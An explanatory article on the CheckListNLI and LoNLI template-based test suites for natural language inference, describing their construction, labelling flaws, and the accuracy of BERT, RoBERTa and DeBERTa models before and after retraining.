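# CheckListNLI and LoNLI: Testing the Reasoning of Natural Language Inference Models

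## What the test suites are and how they were built

CheckListNLI and LoNLI are two sets of short English sentences that test which kinds of reasoning a language model can do. Ishan Tarunesh, Somak Aditya and Monojit Choudhury built both and described them in *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (2021) and *LoNLI* (2021). They wrote templates, which are sentence patterns with blanks, and used a program to fill the blanks with items such as names, jobs and cities. CheckListNLI has 194 templates and about 184,000 examples. LoNLI, its enlarged successor, has 363 templates and 363,000 examples.

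Both suites test natural language inference (NLI), in which a model labels the relation between a premise and a hypothesis as entailment, contradiction, or neutral. If the premise is "Jeff has two coins and Don has one," the hypothesis "Jeff has more coins than Don" must be true, so the correct label is entailment. "Don has more coins than Jeff" must be false, so the label is contradiction. "Jeff is a lawyer" could be true or false, so the label is neutral.

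### Why accuracy on MultiNLI was not enough

The models in these papers belong to four related families, and they learned the task from MultiNLI, a 2018 dataset of about 433,000 pairs written by crowd workers. Google released BERT in 2018, a neural network trained to predict hidden words in a large body of text. DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to reproduce BERT's outputs. Facebook's RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer on more text, and Microsoft's DeBERTa changes how the network handles word positions. By 2021 the large version of RoBERTa labelled about 90 percent of MultiNLI's test pairs correctly.

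It is hard to draw conclusions about reasoning from that figure. A typical MultiNLI pair calls for several kinds of reasoning, so a wrong answer does not show which kind failed. Some kinds are rare. Pilot studies for an earlier project found few MultiNLI pairs that need arithmetic, and a model could get all of them wrong with almost no effect on its total score. The crowd workers also used "not" so often in contradictions that a model can score well by treating the word as a sign of contradiction, without working out what the sentence means. Tarunesh and colleagues cite several studies in which models with high benchmark scores failed on much simpler sentences.

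Aditya and Choudhury worked at Microsoft Research India in Bengaluru when the CheckListNLI paper came out, and Aditya later became an assistant professor at IIT Kharagpur. Tarunesh did the work as a student at IIT Bombay. The motive for the whole line of work, according to Aditya's research page, *Reasoning in NLP*, is that a model that supposedly understands language should be able to show that it can reason "across various dimensions". Aditya's stated goal is to evaluate, enhance and explain that ability.

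### CheckList

The method came from Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, who published CheckList in 2020. They borrowed from software engineering, where a tester can check a program by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs, without reading the code. Someone using CheckList first lists the capabilities a language system ought to have and then writes small tests for each. There are three types:

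- A minimum functionality test is a simple example with a known right answer, much like a unit test in programming.
- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as a person's name. The model passes if its prediction stays the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the prediction a particular way. Adding an insult to a restaurant review, for example, should not make a model rate the review as more positive.

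Invariance and directional expectation tests don't require knowing the right label, only whether and how the answer should change when the input does. Tarunesh and colleagues gave every template a fixed correct label, so their suites consist of minimum functionality tests. A user can approximate an invariance test by comparing results on two templates that differ in one phrase, such as "before" and "earlier than". But the program fills each template separately, so the user is comparing two averages rather than matched pairs of examples.

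CheckList also came with free software for filling templates, and Tarunesh and colleagues used it. But CheckList lacked a list of capabilities suited to inference. Ribeiro and colleagues had focused mostly on robustness, and their list left out causal, spatial and pragmatic reasoning.

### From TaxiNLI to 17 capabilities

The list of reasoning types came from TaxiNLI, a 2020 project by Pratik Joshi, Aditya, Aalok Sathe and Choudhury. They drew up a taxonomy of the reasoning that NLI requires and used it to label existing data, which Microsoft's *TaxiNLI* page describes as 10,000 MultiNLI examples. According to Aditya, the models in that study often could not do causal, numerical, spatial or temporal reasoning, but could identify which type of reasoning a new example required.

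TaxiNLI divides inferences into three broad groups. Linguistic inferences depend only on the wording, logical inferences go beyond the wording but need no outside facts, and knowledge inferences need outside facts. Tarunesh and colleagues preferred this scheme to several others because its categories overlap little. The table-reasoning dataset InfoTabs, for instance, puts "named entities" on the same level as "negation", though it is unclear what type of reasoning "named entities" describes.

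The test suites have 17 categories, adapted from the 15 at the lowest level of TaxiNLI's taxonomy. The authors restored numerical reasoning, which TaxiNLI had dropped because MultiNLI contained so little of it. They also added a pragmatic group with two categories: presupposition, which covers what a speaker takes for granted, and implicature, which covers what a speaker suggests without saying. They merged factivity, the category for verbs and phrases that commit a speaker to a fact, into presupposition.

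The examples below follow templates in the two suites. The counts are those in the CheckListNLI paper.

| Group | Capability | Templates | Premise → hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Lexical | 9 | Paul is happy. → Paul is glad. | entailment |
| Linguistic | Syntactic | 8 | Ed is a judge and Sue is too. → Sue is a judge. | entailment |
| Logical | Negation | 7 | Ann, but not Tom, is a dancer. → Tom is a dancer. | contradiction |
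| Logical | Boolean | 27 | Ann or Joan is kind. → Ann is kind. | neutral |
| Logical | Comparative | 22 | Amy is taller than Bob. Bob is taller than Cal. → Amy is taller than Cal. | entailment |
| Logical | Conditional | 2 | If nobody buys the clip, Carl will. Jo bought it. → Carl bought it. | contradiction |
| Logical | Quantifier | 12 | None of the cups are red. → Some of the cups are red. | contradiction |
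| Logical | Numerical | 12 | Jeff has 5 dollars. He receives 3 more. → Jeff has 8 dollars. | entailment |
| Logical | Coreference | 8 | Raj and Ann are friends. He is a cook and she is a poet. → Ann is a poet. | entailment |
| Logical | Spatial | 8 | Amy was facing north and turned right. → Amy is facing east. | entailment |
| Logical | Temporal | 24 | Jane has Latin, then physics, then art. → Latin is the first class. | entailment |
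| Logical | Relational | 3 | Raj and his mother went to the park. → Raj went with a stranger. | contradiction |
| Logical | Causal | 6 | Fay taught Ruth history. → Ruth learnt history from Fay. | entailment |
| Knowledge | Taxonomic | 6 | All mammals give birth to live young. → Elephants do. | entailment |
| Knowledge | World | 5 | Omar lives in Lahore. → Omar lives in Pakistan. | entailment |
| Pragmatic | Presupposition | 17 | Martin has stopped smoking. → Martin used to smoke. | entailment |
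| Pragmatic | Implicature | 19 | Some of the cups are red. → Not all of the cups are red. | entailment |

These counts add up to 195, one more than the paper's stated total of 194. The number of examples is consistent with 194 templates. The authors generated 1,000 examples for each of the 183 templates outside the knowledge group and 100 for each of the 11 inside it, so the total is 183 × 1,000 + 11 × 100 = 184,100.

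The capabilities overlap. Comparing distances between cities is a spatial test that also requires numerical reasoning. Most implicature templates depend on quantifiers, counting, or the words "and" and "or". Relational reasoning is part of so many logical templates that only three are devoted to it alone. LoNLI also has some deliberately mixed templates, such as one that combines comparison, negation and an omitted phrase in a single sentence.

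### Building a template

The construction is easiest to follow with one template, "NAME1 and NAME2 are from COUNTRY1 and COUNTRY2 respectively".

For each capability, the authors listed the phenomena to test. For spatial reasoning, these were relative position, compass direction and distance. Here the capability is boolean, and the phenomenon is what they call ordered resolution, in which a reader has to match two lists item by item.

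**Write the sentences.** The pattern above is the premise. The simplest hypothesis is "NAME1 is from COUNTRY1".

This hypothesis follows from the premise whatever goes in the blanks, so the label is entailment for every example the template can produce, and nobody has to label the examples one at a time.

The program fills each blank with a word from its lexicon, the list of words allowed there. Using lists of names and countries, it produces sentences such as "George and Michael are from Germany and Australia respectively". Numbered blanks get different words. Otherwise, both countries could be Germany, and the later variant "George is from COUNTRY2" would sometimes be true.

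Changing the hypothesis to "NAME1 is from COUNTRY2" gives a variant whose label is contradiction. Adding "not" reverses the labels, so "NAME1 is not from COUNTRY2" is an entailment. Variants can also list three, four or five people, and the hypothesis can concern any one of them.

Many LoNLI templates are variants of one another. The repository page for Microsoft's *LoNLI v1.0* describes 363 data files, one per template, each named by capability and number. Variants of the "respectively" sentence appear from boolean-20 to boolean-55. If they fill that whole range, they account for 36 files, or a tenth of the suite. Some of the growth from 194 templates to 363 also comes from counting templates differently. In the CheckListNLI paper, a single template about birth years allows either "before" or "after" and either order of the names, whereas the LoNLI files number these combinations separately.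 The 363 templates therefore test far fewer than 363 different things, and the larger suite has not added new phenomena in proportion to its size.

Writing the 363 templates took close to 40 hours, an average of under seven minutes each. This speed helps explain why the method appeals to people and why some of the output is rough. One author wrote the templates and the others checked that the examples were valid. Joshi gave some help with the coreference templates in CheckListNLI.

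### Checking the labels

Assigning labels by template saves a lot of work, but one wrong decision mislabels a thousand examples. To check the labels, two annotators independently labeled five random examples from each template, 970 in total for CheckListNLI and 1,815 for LoNLI. The reported average kappa was 0.81.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

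Here $p_o$ is the share of examples on which the annotators agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If about 45 percent of the labels are entailment, 45 percent contradiction and 10 percent neutral, then $p_e$ is about 0.42, and a kappa of 0.81 means that the annotators agreed on roughly 89 percent of the examples, which is good for this kind of task. Both papers report a kappa of 0.81, even though the later sample is nearly twice as large. The LoNLI paper also repeats the earlier paper's average model scores, so it probably reuses the earlier kappa too.

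Kappa compares the annotators with each other, not with the label the template's author intended, and neither paper reports an overall figure for how often they chose that label. The LoNLI paper does give the annotators' most common answer for its sample templates. They were unanimous on most of these, but on one they split evenly between entailment (the intended label) and neutral. In that example, the premise is that toothpaste and eyeliner lie on a table and Jane asks for the eyeliner, and the hypothesis is that Jane did not ask for the toothpaste. The answer in such cases depends on whether the reader goes by strict logic or by what a speaker would normally mean, and for that reason the suites give identical sentences two different labels in a few places.

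People can also agree on a logically wrong label because they read a sentence the same way. One conditional example in the released data begins "If Peter passes all the subjects, he will get the scholarship". Peter then fails music, and the example is labeled as entailing that he did not get the scholarship. That does not follow logically, because the first sentence doesn't specify what happens if he fails. Most people read "if" as "only if" here, and the template classifies that reading as logical reasoning. The conditional example in the table above has the same problem. In another template, "Evelyn is weaker than Billy but not Michael" is labeled as entailing that Evelyn is stronger than Michael, when the two could be equally strong. A model that answers "neutral" on any of these examples is arguably right but gets no credit.

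The LoNLI paper's table of samples contains one outright error. The premise names Martin and Jill as children of Susan, the hypothesis is that Susan has at least two children, and the label is contradiction, with both annotators apparently agreeing. This is a misprint, because file numerical-20 in the released data labels exactly this pattern entailment, as do the corresponding files for three and five children. The contradiction label most likely belongs to a template whose hypothesis gives too low a count, as in the matching row of the CheckListNLI paper, where the premise names five children of Ruth and the hypothesis is that Ruth has one.

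### How good the design is

The authors tried to avoid the kind of words that reveal the label in MultiNLI, and they largely succeeded for single words. By their count, entailment and contradiction are about equally common for most keywords in LoNLI. "Not" is the important case, and the reversed variants of the "respectively" template show how they balanced it. Longer phrases can still reveal the label. In the released data, hypotheses of the form "Karen has only 1 children" are labelled contradiction. This does no harm when testing a model that hasn't seen the suite, but it matters when someone trains a model on it.

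Only about one row in ten of the released data is neutral, and those rows are concentrated in a few capabilities, mainly lexical, comparative, boolean and quantifier reasoning. Tarunesh and colleagues acknowledge the shortage and explain that neutral pairs are hard to generate automatically. A model that never answered "neutral" and guessed at random between the other two labels would therefore score about 45 percent on the suite, well above the 33 percent expected from guessing among all three.

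Coverage is also uneven. File numbers for boolean, temporal and comparative templates run to at least 61, 59 and 53, so these three capabilities probably supply almost half of LoNLI and dominate any overall average. The authors say their causal test cases are limited. Those templates mainly use paired verbs such as teach and learn or lend and borrow, plus a few about people or objects that move from one place to another, and none test whether one event caused another. Coverage of world knowledge shrank between the two papers. CheckListNLI had templates on Nobel Prize winners and on what happens to a car's speed when the driver brakes. The LoNLI paper describes only cities and the countries they belong to, so a LoNLI score for "world" measures only knowledge of geography.

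Some sentences are also poor English. The causal template treats "bought" and "taught" alike, so the data include "Jessica bought a phone to Johnny". A model may get such a row wrong because of the grammar.

### Earlier synthetic tests, and the publication history

Other researchers had already generated NLI tests from patterns. The best known set is HANS, which Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019, with 30,000 examples. It tests whether models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. A typical pair is "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president". HANS is deliberately hard, because a model that relies on this shortcut will get such pairs wrong. The "semantic fragments" of Kyle Richardson and colleagues (2020) are more like LoNLI. They are eight small generated sets, each for a particular piece of logic or a related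 pattern of inference. Other sets cover only pragmatic or only temporal reasoning, and the temporal one has 1.1 million examples.

LoNLI has fewer examples of any one phenomenon than a specialised set, but it tests 17 capabilities in the same format with the same lexicons, so a researcher can compare a model's counting with its handling of "or". Most of the templates are simple enough for a child to answer, and the authors did not write them to trick anyone, so a failure on LoNLI is easier to interpret than a failure on HANS.

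Anyone who downloads the public data to check the CheckListNLI paper's figures will be running a different and larger set of tests. That paper, *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT*, appeared as a preprint in July 2021. Microsoft opened the public repository that October. According to the file history of Microsoft's *LoNLI v1.0* (2021), the data files were added on 8 November, and they were already the 363-template version. The repository's description still links the data to the preprint, but notes that the preprint "is outdated" and that an updated paper was under review. The journal *Language Resources and Evaluation* published the updated version, the LoNLI paper, in 2023. Microsoft's *LoNLI* (2024) download page, dated May 2024, still offers the version from October 2021.

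## What the tests found in fixed models

Tarunesh and colleagues first tested models already trained on MultiNLI, without further training. Every model did much worse on the simple template sentences than on MultiNLI. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MultiNLI test | CheckListNLI (194 templates) | LoNLI (363 templates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT-base | 82.2 | 54.6 | 50.9 |
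| BERT-base | 84.5 | 59.4 | 53.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.3 | 69.9 | 69.8 |

All four models date from 2018 to 2020, so these scores don't show how well current systems perform. The two lower scores on LoNLI were poor even for their time, not far above the roughly 45 percent a model could get by guessing and never answering "neutral".

The LoNLI column comes from the first version of that paper, dated December 2021. A later version reprints the averages from the 194-template suite, apparently by mistake. The scores that Tarunesh and colleagues published for each capability show that the first version's averages are right. To reach the later version's average of 59.4 over the 363 templates, BERT would need about 95 percent on the Boolean ones, where the stronger RoBERTa got only 66. To reach the first version's 53.4, it would need about 60 percent, which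 is believable.

The two columns may not describe the same BERT. CheckListNLI used publicly available copies of BERT and DistilBERT already trained on MultiNLI. LoNLI reports that no such copies were available and that the authors trained their own. Yet the MultiNLI scores in both papers are identical to the decimal. If the copies differed, that could account for some of BERT's six-point drop between the suites.

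### Scores by capability

Because a few capabilities dominate the overall averages, the scores for single capabilities are more informative. This table gives a selection, in percent.

| Capability | BERT, 194 templates | RoBERTa, 194 templates | BERT, 363 templates | RoBERTa, 363 templates | DeBERTa, 363 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 96 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Presupposition | 93 | 99 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
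| Causal | 70 | 93 | 78 | 97 | 98 |
| Coreference | 59 | 74 | 52 | 82 | 84 |
| Quantifier | 45 | 67 | 49 | 64 | 65 |
| Conditional | 52 | 82 | 56 | 66 | 35 |
| Spatial | 53 | 36 | 52 | 54 | 54 |
| World | 37 | 68 | 90 | 99 | 99 |
| Implicature | 30 | 35 | 25 | 31 | 30 |

The models did best on syntax and presupposition, but the presupposition scores may overstate their ability. The presupposition examples in the papers are all entailments that reuse the premise's words, such as "Sarah's brother is jolly" followed by "Sarah has a brother". A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap would get these right.

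Models scored much higher on world knowledge in LoNLI than in CheckListNLI, but only because LoNLI kept just the questions about cities and countries, which the models could answer.

RoBERTa did worse than BERT on only one capability in this selection, spatial reasoning. CheckListNLI has only eight spatial templates, with scores listed for four of them. RoBERTa did slightly better than BERT on those four combined, so its whole deficit comes from the other four. The deficit disappears with LoNLI's 30 spatial templates. The 2021 result probably reflects a few particular sentence patterns rather than a general weakness of RoBERTa in spatial reasoning.

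DeBERTa's 35 percent on conditionals is also hard to interpret, because at least some of the labels are logically wrong, as in the "If Peter passes" example. The authors did not publish the individual answers, so the paper doesn't show how often DeBERTa lost points for a correct "neutral".

### Opposite labels and the birth-year templates

A score on a single template can be badly misleading. One group of templates gives two birth years, as in "Grace was born in 2004 and Susan was born in 1998", followed by a hypothesis about who was born first. The hypothesis is true in half of these templates and false in the other half.

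| Wording of the hypothesis | Correct label | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "before" or "after" | entailment | 2.7 | 41.5 | 95.6 |
| "before" or "after" | contradiction | 95.8 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| "earlier than" or "later than" | entailment | 93.0 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| "earlier than" or "later than" | contradiction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The two rows together show that neither BERT nor RoBERTa was comparing years. BERT answered "contradiction" nearly every time and RoBERTa "entailment", so RoBERTa did well on the first row and BERT on the second. BERT averaged 49 percent and RoBERTa 48 percent. When the wording changed to "earlier than" or "later than", BERT switched to favouring "entailment", although the meaning was the same.

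In the main text of the LoNLI paper, Tarunesh and colleagues write that all the models struggle to compare ages from birth years. They contradict this in the appendix, where they write that RoBERTa seems able to do it, citing its scores of 93.0, 85.4 and 98.7 on three templates. But the correct label on all three is entailment, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100.

The same check shows where a model did have the ability. On templates with premises like "Raj and Ann are friends. He is a cook and she is a poet," BERT scored 99.5 percent when the hypothesis named the right job and 4.7 percent when it named the other person's job. RoBERTa scored 97.7 and 92.6 percent. RoBERTa must have been using the pronouns and the gender of the names, because a model that always gave the same answer could not score high on both.

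CheckListNLI put all the false pairings of person and country from its "respectively" examples into one template, on which BERT scored 46.0 percent and RoBERTa 49.5. It calls a model "unsure" about any template where the model scores between 20 and 80 percent, so it counted both models as unsure here. LoNLI has a separate template for each person, and its results show that the models were nearly always right about the first person and nearly always wrong about the second. Given "Katherine and Daniel are from Libya and India respectively", the false hypothesis about the first person is "Katherine is from India". RoBERTa was right on 94.8 percent of such examples and BERT on 90.7. The false hypothesis about the second person is "Daniel is from Libya", and there RoBERTa was right on 1.4 percent and BERT on 0.1.

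A likely reason is word overlap. The premise contains the string "Daniel are from Libya", which nearly matches the false hypothesis, but nothing as close to "Katherine is from India". HANS was designed to catch this sort of shortcut. Adding "not" to the hypothesis exposed a different shortcut. All four models scored zero when a hypothesis with "not" was true, presumably because they treated the word as a sign of contradiction.

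### Other consistent failures

The models also often failed to answer "neutral" when the premise neither implied nor contradicted the hypothesis. "Ann or Barbara is optimistic" doesn't imply that Ann is, but no model answered "neutral" on more than 2 percent of such examples. If Philip is more handsome than both Frances and Kevin, we still don't know which of those two is more handsome, and all four models scored zero on such examples.

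Counting gave mixed results. When a premise listed four people, each as "the child of Ron", RoBERTa and DeBERTa always correctly accepted that Ron had at least four children. Given "Michelle, Steve, Christopher and Mike are the only children of Sam", they almost never accepted that Sam had exactly four. The authors suspect that these models could not really count and relied on accidental patterns in the wording. That seems right, since both problems need the same count.

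Some of LoNLI's conclusions do not match its scores for DeBERTa. LoNLI states that all the models fail to identify the first or last of three events, but DeBERTa scored 83.9 percent on the "first" template and 98.5 percent on the "last" one. It also states that all the models fail on sentences like "Sue but not Harry is a dentist", where DeBERTa scored 82.6 percent. Both statements also appear in CheckListNLI, whose main analysis covered only the three older models. The authors probably carried them over without checking them against DeBERTa's results.

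### Differences within one template

Accuracy also varied within single templates, depending on which words filled the blanks. For the premise "NAME1, but not NAME2, is a PROFESSION", the hypothesis that NAME2 has that profession is false whatever the profession is. Tarunesh and colleagues generated 100 examples for each combination of profession and gender of the names, and measured BERT's accuracy on each set.

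| Profession | Male names | Female names |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0% | 1% |
| Politician | 2% | 35% |
| Singer | 49% | 77% |
| Doctor | 80% | 77% |
| Professor | 92% | 83% |

BERT had no general grasp of "but not". Its average score on this template depends mostly on which professions are in the lexicon, so a list with more doctors and fewer engineers would have given a much better result.

The authors describe the effect of gender as limited. It is smaller than the effect of profession, but across the 16 professions they tested, BERT averaged about 24 percent with male names and 34 percent with female names. With 100 examples for each gender, the gap for politicians is far too large to be due to chance.

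Changing the adjective had a similar effect. "Emily is poor. Nancy is poorer." entails that Nancy is poorer than Emily, and the same holds for any other adjective. With male names, BERT scored 0 percent for "big", 16 percent for "sweet", 56 percent for "tall" and 100 percent for "creepy". The gender of the names made almost no difference in this test.

In CheckListNLI, BERT scored in the "unsure" range on 58 of the 194 templates, DistilBERT on 52 and RoBERTa on 28. The authors take this as evidence that RoBERTa behaves more consistently. It probably does, but the count doesn't separate middling scores caused by sensitivity to particular words, as with the professions, from those caused by templates that combine several problems, as with "respectively". A model can also be consistent by being wrong every time, as RoBERTa was about false birth-year comparisons.

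A linear regression across the whole suite tested for word effects by relating accuracy to the kinds of blank in a template. Years had a strongly negative coefficient, and colours a positive one. Each kind of blank appears in only a few kinds of template, so these coefficients are weak evidence about years or colours themselves. Years lower the predicted score because the models could not do the birth-year problems.

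### Identical sentences with different labels

Where identical sentences have different labels, the labels differ because the premise can be read in two ways. On the logical reading, "some of the balls are purple" means that at least one is, and perhaps all are. On the pragmatic reading, it means that some are and some are not, since a speaker who knew that all the balls were purple would normally have said so. The implicature templates use the pragmatic reading, and the matching templates under other capabilities use the logical one.

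| Premise → hypothesis | Capability | Label | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the balls are purple. → All of them are. | Implicature | contradiction | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same | Quantifier | neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A plate and silverware lie on the table. Barbara asked for the plate. → She also asked for the silverware. | Implicature | contradiction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
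| Same | Boolean | neutral | 33.8 | 18.4 | 99.8 |

No model can average more than 50 percent on such a pair, because an answer that is right under one label is wrong under the other. A model that understood the sentence perfectly would score 100 percent under one label and 0 percent under the other, which is the best possible result.

The low implicature scores are partly a product of the labels, so an implicature score of 35 percent does not mean that RoBERTa could understand about a third of what speakers imply. RoBERTa's answers fit a logical reading of Barbara's request, which is defensible, but they got no credit under implicature and nearly full credit under Boolean reasoning.

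The labels don't account for all of the failures, though. Tarunesh and colleagues point out that the models switched between readings from one template to the next. RoBERTa's answers followed the pragmatic reading for the purple balls and the logical reading for the silverware. BERT's answers about the silverware were often wrong on both readings. It answered "neutral" about a third of the time and never answered "contradiction", so the rest of its answers must have been "entailment", which would mean that asking for a plate implies asking for silverware too.

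In LoNLI's third pair, the premise is that all of the postcards are pink and the hypothesis is that some of them are. The logical label is entailment and the pragmatic label is contradiction. DeBERTa always chose contradiction, which is consistent with its pragmatic answer about "some" and "all". BERT scored zero under both labels, so it must have answered "neutral".

### RoBERTa against BERT

The 2021 paper *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* compared the base version of BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, with the large version of RoBERTa, which has about 355 million. Its title suggests a comparison of two ways of building a model, but the difference in size also matters because models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) usually perform better. Google had also released a large BERT with about 340 million parameters, which would have made a much fairer comparison.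 The paper tested neither that model nor the base version of RoBERTa.

RoBERTa-large scored 8.8 points higher than BERT-base on CheckListNLI and 13.1 points higher on LoNLI. DeBERTa-large, which is about as big as RoBERTa-large, beat it by only 1.7 and 3.3 points. These differences are consistent with size explaining much of RoBERTa's advantage over BERT, but they don't establish it, because RoBERTa had also learned from about ten times as much text. The results support the narrower claim that this particular RoBERTa was more accurate than this particular BERT on most of the capabilities.

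### Later tests of language models

Nobody appears to have published a run of a current large language model on LoNLI, though it would be easy to do because Tarunesh and colleagues released every premise, hypothesis and label. A current model could very likely compare two birth years. But even a perfect reasoner would score below 100 because of the twin templates and the mistaken labels. A model may also have seen the answers in training, since they have been public since 2021.

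Other researchers have since worked on the problems that make LoNLI's scores hard to interpret. *SpaceNLI* is also a set of NLI examples generated from patterns, but it covers only spatial reasoning. Experts assigned its labels. Its creators argue that ordinary accuracy is too lenient for such data and propose a stricter measure, pattern accuracy. The NLI systems they tested got moderate results. For LoNLI, a stricter measure would also have to take opposite labels into account, since BERT looked excellent on several single templates just by favouring one answer.

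Popular tests of logic may mix several reasoning skills, so their scores don't measure logic alone. This concern motivated both LoNLI and *DivLogicEval*, by Chung, Liu and colleagues. *DivLogicEval* tests large language models on classical logic and combines varied statements in counterintuitive ways, which should make it harder for a model to reach the answer from general knowledge.

Aditya's later work has moved from templates to altered questions. *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-guided Interventions* (2024) applies the idea to mathematics and programming. Aditya and coauthors first listed the logical and linguistic factors that affect how a problem is solved, much as LoNLI starts from a list of capabilities. They then changed existing problems one factor at a time, partly by hand and partly by program, without targeting any particular model's weaknesses.

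The most recent of these tests is *PragWorld* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, including Aditya, 2025). The researchers made small changes to conversations and asked yes-or-no questions about them. For example, they might replace the watermelons a speaker left in the garage with oranges, or change "and" to "or". The test has 2,614 altered conversations, 500 of them written by hand. In its answer key, "some" always implies "not all", which avoids LoNLI's conflicting labels.

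The main measure is robust accuracy, the share of conversations for which a model answers the original and every altered version correctly. These are the results for three of the models on the handwritten part, in percent.

| Model | Original | Altered | Robust | Answer is "yes" | Answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 42.9 | 52.7 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek-Inst (16B) | 75.5 | 74.1 | 46.9 | 77.3 | 70.9 |
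| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 74.5 | 73.9 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 96.9 |

Vashistha and colleagues conclude from the low robust accuracy that the models' representation of a conversation is brittle. The table supports this less strongly than it seems to, because all three models did about as well on the altered conversations as on the originals, so the changes did not make the questions harder on average. Robust accuracy is low largely because one mistake makes a whole group count as wrong, and the handwritten part has six or seven altered versions of each starting conversation.

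The last two columns show that GPT-3.5 and Phi-3-mini were right on nearly all the questions whose answer was "no" but on little more than half of those whose answer was "yes", so they leaned heavily towards "no". BERT had a stronger bias of this kind with birth years. All the models in the study are small or old by current standards, so the results don't show whether a leading model would do the same.

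## What retraining the models showed

A model can fail a test because it can't do the reasoning involved or because its training data had too few examples of it. Testing alone can't separate these explanations, but further training can help, since a model that only lacked examples should improve once it gets some. In the LoNLI paper, Tarunesh and colleagues trained models on other researchers' datasets, on small shares of LoNLI, and on LoNLI with one capability left out.

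### Training on other datasets

The authors wanted to know whether existing data could repair the weaknesses they had found. They took BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, both already trained on MultiNLI, and trained a separate copy of each on one of three datasets:

- CLCD has 60,000 generated examples about logic. Its original labels only separate contradictions from everything else, so the authors relabelled it with the usual three labels.
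- IMPPRES has 25,000 generated examples about implicature and presupposition.
- ANLI, or Adversarial NLI, has 162,000 examples. The people who wrote them were trying to fool a leading model.

The authors report the change in accuracy for eight capabilities, in percentage points.

| Capability | BERT, CLCD | BERT, IMPPRES | BERT, ANLI | RoBERTa, CLCD | RoBERTa, IMPPRES | RoBERTa, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
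| Boolean | +2.0 | −19.4 | −12.9 | −9.7 | −17.7 | −14.0 |
| Comparative | −2.3 | −12.8 | −16.1 | −11.9 | −16.1 | −17.3 |
| Quantifier | −5.4 | +0.6 | −2.5 | −13.2 | −9.5 | −17.1 |
| Numerical | −15.6 | +8.7 | −4.5 | −28.3 | −13.1 | −24.5 |
| Spatial | +3.9 | 0.0 | −13.4 | −3.7 | −6.0 | −21.1 |
| Temporal | −22.6 | +0.6 | −7.4 | −30.5 | −12.0 | −15.9 |
| Taxonomic | −3.4 | +12.1 | −4.4 | −12.7 | +4.6 | −16.3 |
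| Implicature | −12.1 | +2.7 | −3.4 | −0.7 | small gain | −6.4 |

Most scores fell after retraining, and even targeted training helped little. Training on IMPPRES raised BERT's implicature score by less than 3 points. RoBERTa got worse at boolean, comparative and quantifier reasoning after training on CLCD, which targets those three kinds of reasoning. RoBERTa's largest loss was 30 points on temporal reasoning, also after training on CLCD.

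The paper's description of the ANLI results doesn't match these numbers. According to the paper, all capabilities suffered "marginally" and BERT declined more than RoBERTa. But RoBERTa lost more than BERT on all eight capabilities, and the average losses, about 17 points for RoBERTa and 8 for BERT, are not marginal. The paper also reports that numerical reasoning suffered the most from both CLCD and IMPPRES, but BERT's numerical score rose by 9 points after retraining on IMPPRES.

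RoBERTa started with higher scores, so its scores had further to fall. The training settings may also have hurt it. Tarunesh and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) of 0.00005 and batches of only four or eight examples. RoBERTa's creators had used rates between 0.00001 and 0.00003 and batches of 16 or 32. Large adjustments based on few examples can easily damage what a network has already learned. Tarunesh and colleagues also tried lower rates in their later experiments.

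### Why the scores fell

Researchers call this kind of loss forgetting. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors on the training examples. If those examples all come from CLCD, training can improve performance on CLCD while harming the skills the network learned from MultiNLI. Mixing the two datasets prevents much of this, because errors on MultiNLI examples then also count toward the total error that training reduces.

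A result in the earlier CheckListNLI paper fits this explanation. Tarunesh and colleagues tested a public RoBERTa-large trained on ANLI, MultiNLI and two other large datasets, SNLI and FEVER. It scored 71.1 percent on the 194 templates, 2.9 points more than the RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI alone, and its accuracy varied less within templates. So ANLI is not harmful in itself. But the comparison is imperfect, because this model also trained on SNLI and FEVER, and the test used the older suite.

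Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, compared models trained on ordinary data and then on a test suite alone with models trained on a mixture of the two. The suites covered sentiment analysis, paraphrase identification and reading comprehension. Training on the suite alone greatly improved performance on the kinds of test the models had been trained on, but could worsen performance on ordinary data. Some models learned degenerate solutions that passed the tests but failed badly on ordinary data. Mixing in ordinary data prevented such solutions.

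A model that appears to forget may have started to favour a different label rather than lost the ability to reason. BERT scored about 21 percent on LoNLI's numerical templates before the extra training, so a loss of 15.6 points after CLCD leaves it at about 5 percent. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33 percent, so confusion alone does not explain the result. The most likely explanation is that BERT began answering "neutral" most of the time, since few numerical templates have that label. The paper does not include BERT's individual answers, which would confirm or rule this out.

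### Training on small shares of LoNLI

The authors next checked whether some capabilities stay hard when a model trains on LoNLI itself. They trained RoBERTa-large on 1, 2, 10, 20 and 30 percent of the data and tested it on a separate 20 percent. They did this with a model already trained on MultiNLI and with one that was not.

The RoBERTa model already trained on MultiNLI reached 100 percent on 13 of the 17 capabilities after training on only 1 percent of LoNLI. The exceptions were implicature, numerical, quantifier and taxonomic reasoning. The other RoBERTa model did very badly with 1 percent of the data but got close to 100 percent with 2 percent of it. Beyond 10 percent, more data made hardly any difference.

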